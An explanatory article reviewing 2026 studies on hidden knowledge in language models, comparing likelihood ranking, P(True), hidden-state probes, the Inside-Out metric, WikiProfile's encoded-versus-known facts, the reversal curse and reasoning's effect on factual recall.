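Ranking by log-likelihood reveals the least, because the same probabilities determine what the model writes. If a model gives a book's real author a probability of 2% and the only distractor 1%, it passes the ranking test but rarely writes the author's name. Both results come from the same weak preference, so there is no inaccessible knowledge to explain.

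A tester can instead show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The usual score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to replying that the answer is correct. Because the answer is part of the prompt, the model can use associations that run from the answer back to the subject. For example, it may fail to name an author from a title alone but connect the two when given both.

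Yes-or-no replies can hide a model's ability to recognise a correct answer if the model favours one reply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions was valid. Half were, but the model always answered "yes" and so scored 50%. When a valid and an invalid conclusion were paired at random, however, it leaned more strongly towards "yes" for the valid one 89% of the time. Requiring a stronger lean before counting a reply as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%.

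Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on these states, using examples labelled right or wrong. In the logic test, a probe scored the valid conclusion higher in 96% of pairs. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it answers.

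### How *Inside-Out* defines knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues compared all these measures on the same facts in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which can be any rule that gives each answer a number. For one question, they form every possible pair of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, then calculate

K_q = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

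K is the average of K_q over different phrasings of the question. K\* is 1 if K equals 1, meaning every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

K and K\* resemble the Avg@n and Min@n scores of Ammar Khodja and colleagues, but treat aliases more strictly. Those scores combine an entity's names, whereas K\* requires every accepted name to rank above every wrong answer. If "New York City" ranks first but "NYC" ranks below "Boston", K\* is 0.

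A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The three that the study tested were the likelihood of the answer, its length-normalised likelihood, and P(True). The internal score came from a probe.

The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. The candidates for each question were 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1 and one greedy answer. The researchers added the reference answer if the model hadn't sampled it, which happened for 64% of questions. They used only one phrasing of each question to save computing time, so the study doesn't test whether the results hold across phrasings.

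### The maker of the Volvo B58

The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma strongly favoured BMW. The table gives the four scores for each candidate, with the two right answers in bold.

| Answer | Likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volvo Buses** | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
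| **Volvo** | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Likelihood ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs, and ranks "Volvo Buses" above none. K is therefore 3/8, or 0.375. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" the same score as "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as correct. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so both K and K\* are 1.

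Gemma generated "Volvo" in some of its 1,000 samples but never "Volvo Buses". By this definition it knows the answer perfectly, although it would usually output "BMW".

Some of the margins behind that verdict are narrow. The probe gives "Volvo" a score of 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. These scores estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and all six are below one half. The word "Volvo" also appears in the question, so a probe that merely favoured answers sharing a word with the question would get the same perfect result.

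### How much the probe found

The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. K was 40% higher on average, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. These are relative differences, so a 40% advantage could mean a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70. P(True), which involves asking the model about each answer, was always the best external score. It did especially well on Llama, which is why Llama's gap was small.

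For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. A set of 1,000 samples would miss an answer with a probability of 0.3% only about 5% of the time, so the right answers to these questions probably had lower probabilities than that. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never sampled it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the reference answer must also have a likelihood below 1%.

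The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer from the samples. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Sample with the highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

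The probe improved on greedy decoding by only 2.5 points. The rise to 32.0% required someone to supply answers that the model hadn't produced. For about a fifth of all questions, the model had sampled a right answer but the probe ranked a wrong one first. The probe therefore detects some knowledge that free generation misses, but it is far from reliable at picking the right answer.

### Could the probe be detecting something else?

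A probe can predict correctness from features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can succeed on this test by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats a classifier given features of the prompt alone, such as its year, topic and length.

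*Inside-Out* largely avoids this problem because K compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't put one candidate above another. The probe's training examples were also paired, with one right and one wrong answer to each question, and the model had answered all of these questions correctly by greedy decoding. This made it harder for the probe to learn which questions the model could answer instead of which answers were correct.

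Visible features of the answers are harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four finished answers to each of 39 questions and picked a correct one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that saw only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, succeeded 35 times. Most of the sets contained an unreadable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct one. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out logical conclusions, ten visible features of the answers predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

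Short names contain fewer stylistic clues than long answers, but the probe in *Inside-Out* may still have learned partly to prefer neatly written names. In its training data, every right answer was a greedy answer that matched the reference exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at temperature 2, which produces stranger text. The reference answers added to the candidates were also neat, since they came from the dataset, while the other candidates came from the model. A classifier given only the text of the answers would show how much this mattered.

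Luck explains little of the 9%. The counts in the paper's appendix imply roughly 200 distinct wrong answers for each question about a spouse, so random scoring would rank the reference answer first about once in 200 questions.

A more serious possibility is that the reference answer wins by elimination. The hidden states may show that all the sampled names are wrong but contain nothing about the right one. The added reference answer could then rank first, but so could any other name that the model hadn't sampled. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one, and argue that ranking all the candidates is better evidence of knowledge than judging a single answer. But the reference answer was the only candidate that didn't come from the model. Adding several unsampled wrong names of the same type would test this directly. Extra wrong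 names can only lower K\*, so the 9% may be too high.

Villuri and colleagues raise a different objection to claims of hidden knowledge. In their logic tests, the model's output scores contained most of what a probe could find, and the probe's advantage nearly disappeared in larger models. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the output scores correctly ordered 98.0% of valid-invalid pairs, compared with 98.9% for the probe. A tester could therefore recover nearly all the apparently hidden information by correcting the model's bias towards one reply.

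This explanation doesn't fit *Inside-Out* well. K depends only on the order of the answers, and a constant bias towards replying "correct" raises every answer's P(True) without changing that order. The 40% advantage is the probe's advantage over P(True), the best external score. Villuri and colleagues tested synthetic logic and maze problems, not the factual questions, so their result shows what a hidden-knowledge study must rule out more than it refutes this one.

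### What a model's own states add

If a probe predicts a model's correctness equally well from another model's hidden states, it may be using information available to both models, such as how famous the subject is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer a question correctly from the hidden states that either it or another model produced while processing the question.

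On the full sets of factual questions, a model's own states gave little or no consistent advantage in predicting its success. But the models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time, so a signal in Llama's states that predicts Llama's success will usually predict Gemma's too.

The researchers then looked only at questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Here probes of the model's own states did better for all three models on all three factual datasets, but they closed only about 5% of the distance between the best rival probe and perfect prediction. In a later comparison that also allowed probes to use the larger Qwen-3-32B, probes of the three models' own states still ordered right and wrong cases correctly 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points more often. There was no such advantage on mathematics problems.

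Choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the rival probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it has learned about the other model's success now predicts the wrong outcome. This selection may exaggerate the advantage on factual questions, but it produced no advantage in mathematics, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The factual advantage also grew in the deeper layers, as we would expect if it came from retrieving a stored fact.

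Much of the remaining signal came from the names in the question. When the researchers removed everything except names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. A probe may therefore learn that models tend to know facts about famous actors, without detecting whether this model knows a particular actor's birthplace.

The probes in *Masked by Consensus* receive only the question and predict whether the model will answer correctly, while those in *Inside-Out* also receive a proposed answer. *Masked by Consensus* therefore doesn't directly test *Inside-Out*. Even if a second model ranked the proposed answers successfully, the first could still have hidden knowledge, since both may have learned the same fact. A text classifier with little factual knowledge would be a more informative comparison.

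### Stored facts and accessible facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses no probes, so its method works on closed models. The paper distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows, and defines both by what the model writes.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. Two of the questions test encoding, four test knowledge, and four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers give the model the Wikipedia text up to the bassist's name and either let it continue or add a question. To test knowledge, they leave out the text and ask who the bassist was and which band he formed, phrasing each question in two ways.

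Each model answers every question eight times. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

g = c / (c + i)

Answers that are only partly correct or can't be judged don't count. The definitions are then:

- A model has **encoded** a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model **knows** a fact if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions.

These definitions can disagree with *Inside-Out*. If a probe ranks the right answer first but the model never writes it, the fact is perfectly known under *Inside-Out*'s K\* measure. Calderon and colleagues do not count it as known, and count it as encoded only if the original context elicits the answer.

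They tested 13 models with and without thinking, which means writing out reasoning before the answer. Encoding always had to be shown without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from other facts. A selection of the results, as shares of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
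| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The last two columns add up to the share of facts that a model had encoded but didn't know without thinking, which is 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. Thinking recovered 58% of these facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 64% for GPT-5. Across the models trained to think before answering, the recovery rate ranged from about 40% to 65%. The table slightly overstates the benefit of thinking, because it counts the facts that a model gained by thinking but not those it lost.

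The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed. A tester who saw only the failed answers might conclude that the model had never learned the obscure facts.

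### Does the context give the answer away?

The encoding questions supply context but no candidate answers. Elimination and multiple-choice guessing therefore can't explain the results, but the context may make the answer easier to infer. For example, a passage about a 1980s Glasgow band narrows down the possible bassists, even for a model that has never seen Paterson's name in that passage.

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the preceding text, which never contains the answer itself. The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of facts, so the context doesn't make most answers obvious. A stronger model could still infer more answers from the same clues, so some of the 98.1% for Gemini-3-Pro may reflect inference.

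The definitions also widen the gap. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four knowledge questions. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently. It would then meet the encoding criterion 99% of the time and the knowledge criterion only 66% of the time, a 33-point gap even though all the questions are equally hard. In reality, results on questions about the same fact are related, which makes this effect smaller.

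GPT-5 failed the full knowledge test on about 35% of its encoded facts, but on only 17% when the test was limited to the two questions that run in the same direction as the Wikipedia text. The higher figure therefore applies only to a demanding definition of knowledge, though 17% is still a substantial gap between producing a fact in its original context and producing it in answer to a question.

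Wording doesn't seem to explain the gap. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in 104 tests. The direction of the question had a much clearer effect.

### Questions asked in reverse

A model may correctly name the venue where Oasis played their first show but fail to name the band that played its first show there. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and the reversed questions for 74.0%. When they had to answer freely, 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions.

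The difference disappeared when models chose from a displayed list of answers. Nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

The multiple-choice results don't require that conclusion. When the options include "Love and Money", the model can start from the band and check whether Bobby Paterson was its bassist, which is the original direction of the fact. A model that had learned the fact only in that direction could therefore pass the reversed multiple-choice question but would fail to produce the band's name unaided.

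Elimination can also help. In this example, a model can rule out the wrong option Friends Again because, according to the question, former members of that band formed the new one.

Asking each question eight times removes some lucky guesses, but not all. A model that chose at random among four options each time would get more than half of its eight answers right less than 3% of the time. But a model that consistently chose the most plausible-sounding band would give the same answer all eight times. If its preference had nothing to do with the truth, it would be right all eight times on a quarter of the questions.

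### What thinking adds to recall

A model gives better evidence of inaccessible knowledge when it produces the answer without being shown it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, obtained this kind of evidence by switching reasoning on and off in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simpler questions of the four types used in *Inside-Out*.

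They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

An answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. Pass@100 therefore measures whether the model can produce an answer, even if it usually gives a different one.

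Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gains were no clearer for questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, although there were few of these. This suggests reasoning helped the models recall facts as well as break down complicated questions.

Two experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash suggest how reasoning helps. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the simpler questions. Using the phrase once helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra computation. But too much filler lowered performance, and filler never matched real reasoning over the full range of k.

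In the other experiment, the researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned while reasoning. They removed statements that gave away the answer, then supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but did so after receiving its own list of the first nine.

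The filtering removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question. The right name could still appear elsewhere in the list, and then the model only had to pick it out. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognition. The full reasoning runs don't have this weakness, because any name in them came from the model.

With 100 attempts, a model can also succeed by varying its guesses. Calderon and colleagues tested this by checking whether thinking made answers more consistent. In the models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions that a model answered correctly nearly every time, which a wider spread of guesses wouldn't do. In most of the Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, thinking made at least one right answer more likely but consistent success less common, so it may have done little more than vary the guesses.

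Thinking also recovered a much larger share of the facts that a model had encoded than of those it hadn't, for which the rate stayed below 20%. This supports the idea that thinking retrieves stored facts. However, facts that a model hasn't encoded are probably also more obscure and harder to infer, so inference could also explain the difference.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash mentioned. On the simpler questions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the checked facts were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

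These results suggest that "can't reach it" was too strong a conclusion. A model that reliably produces the right answer after thinking probably had the knowledge, but failed to reach it under one set of conditions. Training may improve recall further, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that models don't reason in the best way for recall by default and can learn to do it better.

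### The comparison with human memory

People also recognise things that they can't recall. Calderon and colleagues compare encoded but unrecalled facts to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is confident of knowing a word but can't produce it. Thinking about related things often brings the word back, much as recalling the earlier kings of Nepal helped Gemini name the tenth. Calderon and colleagues also mention the "feeling of knowing", in which people predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall.

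The comparison describes a similar pattern of results, and Calderon and colleagues don't claim that the underlying processes are the same. The human states involve a sense of knowing that comes before the answer. WikiProfile doesn't test for anything like this, because it records only whether the model's answers are right.

Not all tests of models correspond to human recognition. Displayed multiple choice is the closest, since a person taking such a test also sees the options and can rule some out. Likelihood ranking doesn't separate recognition from recall, because ranking and free generation use the same probabilities. When a probe picks out the right answer, a classifier that researchers trained on 2,000 labelled questions does the recognising. The human equivalent would be a scientist identifying the right answer from a brain scan while the person being scanned keeps giving the wrong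 one.
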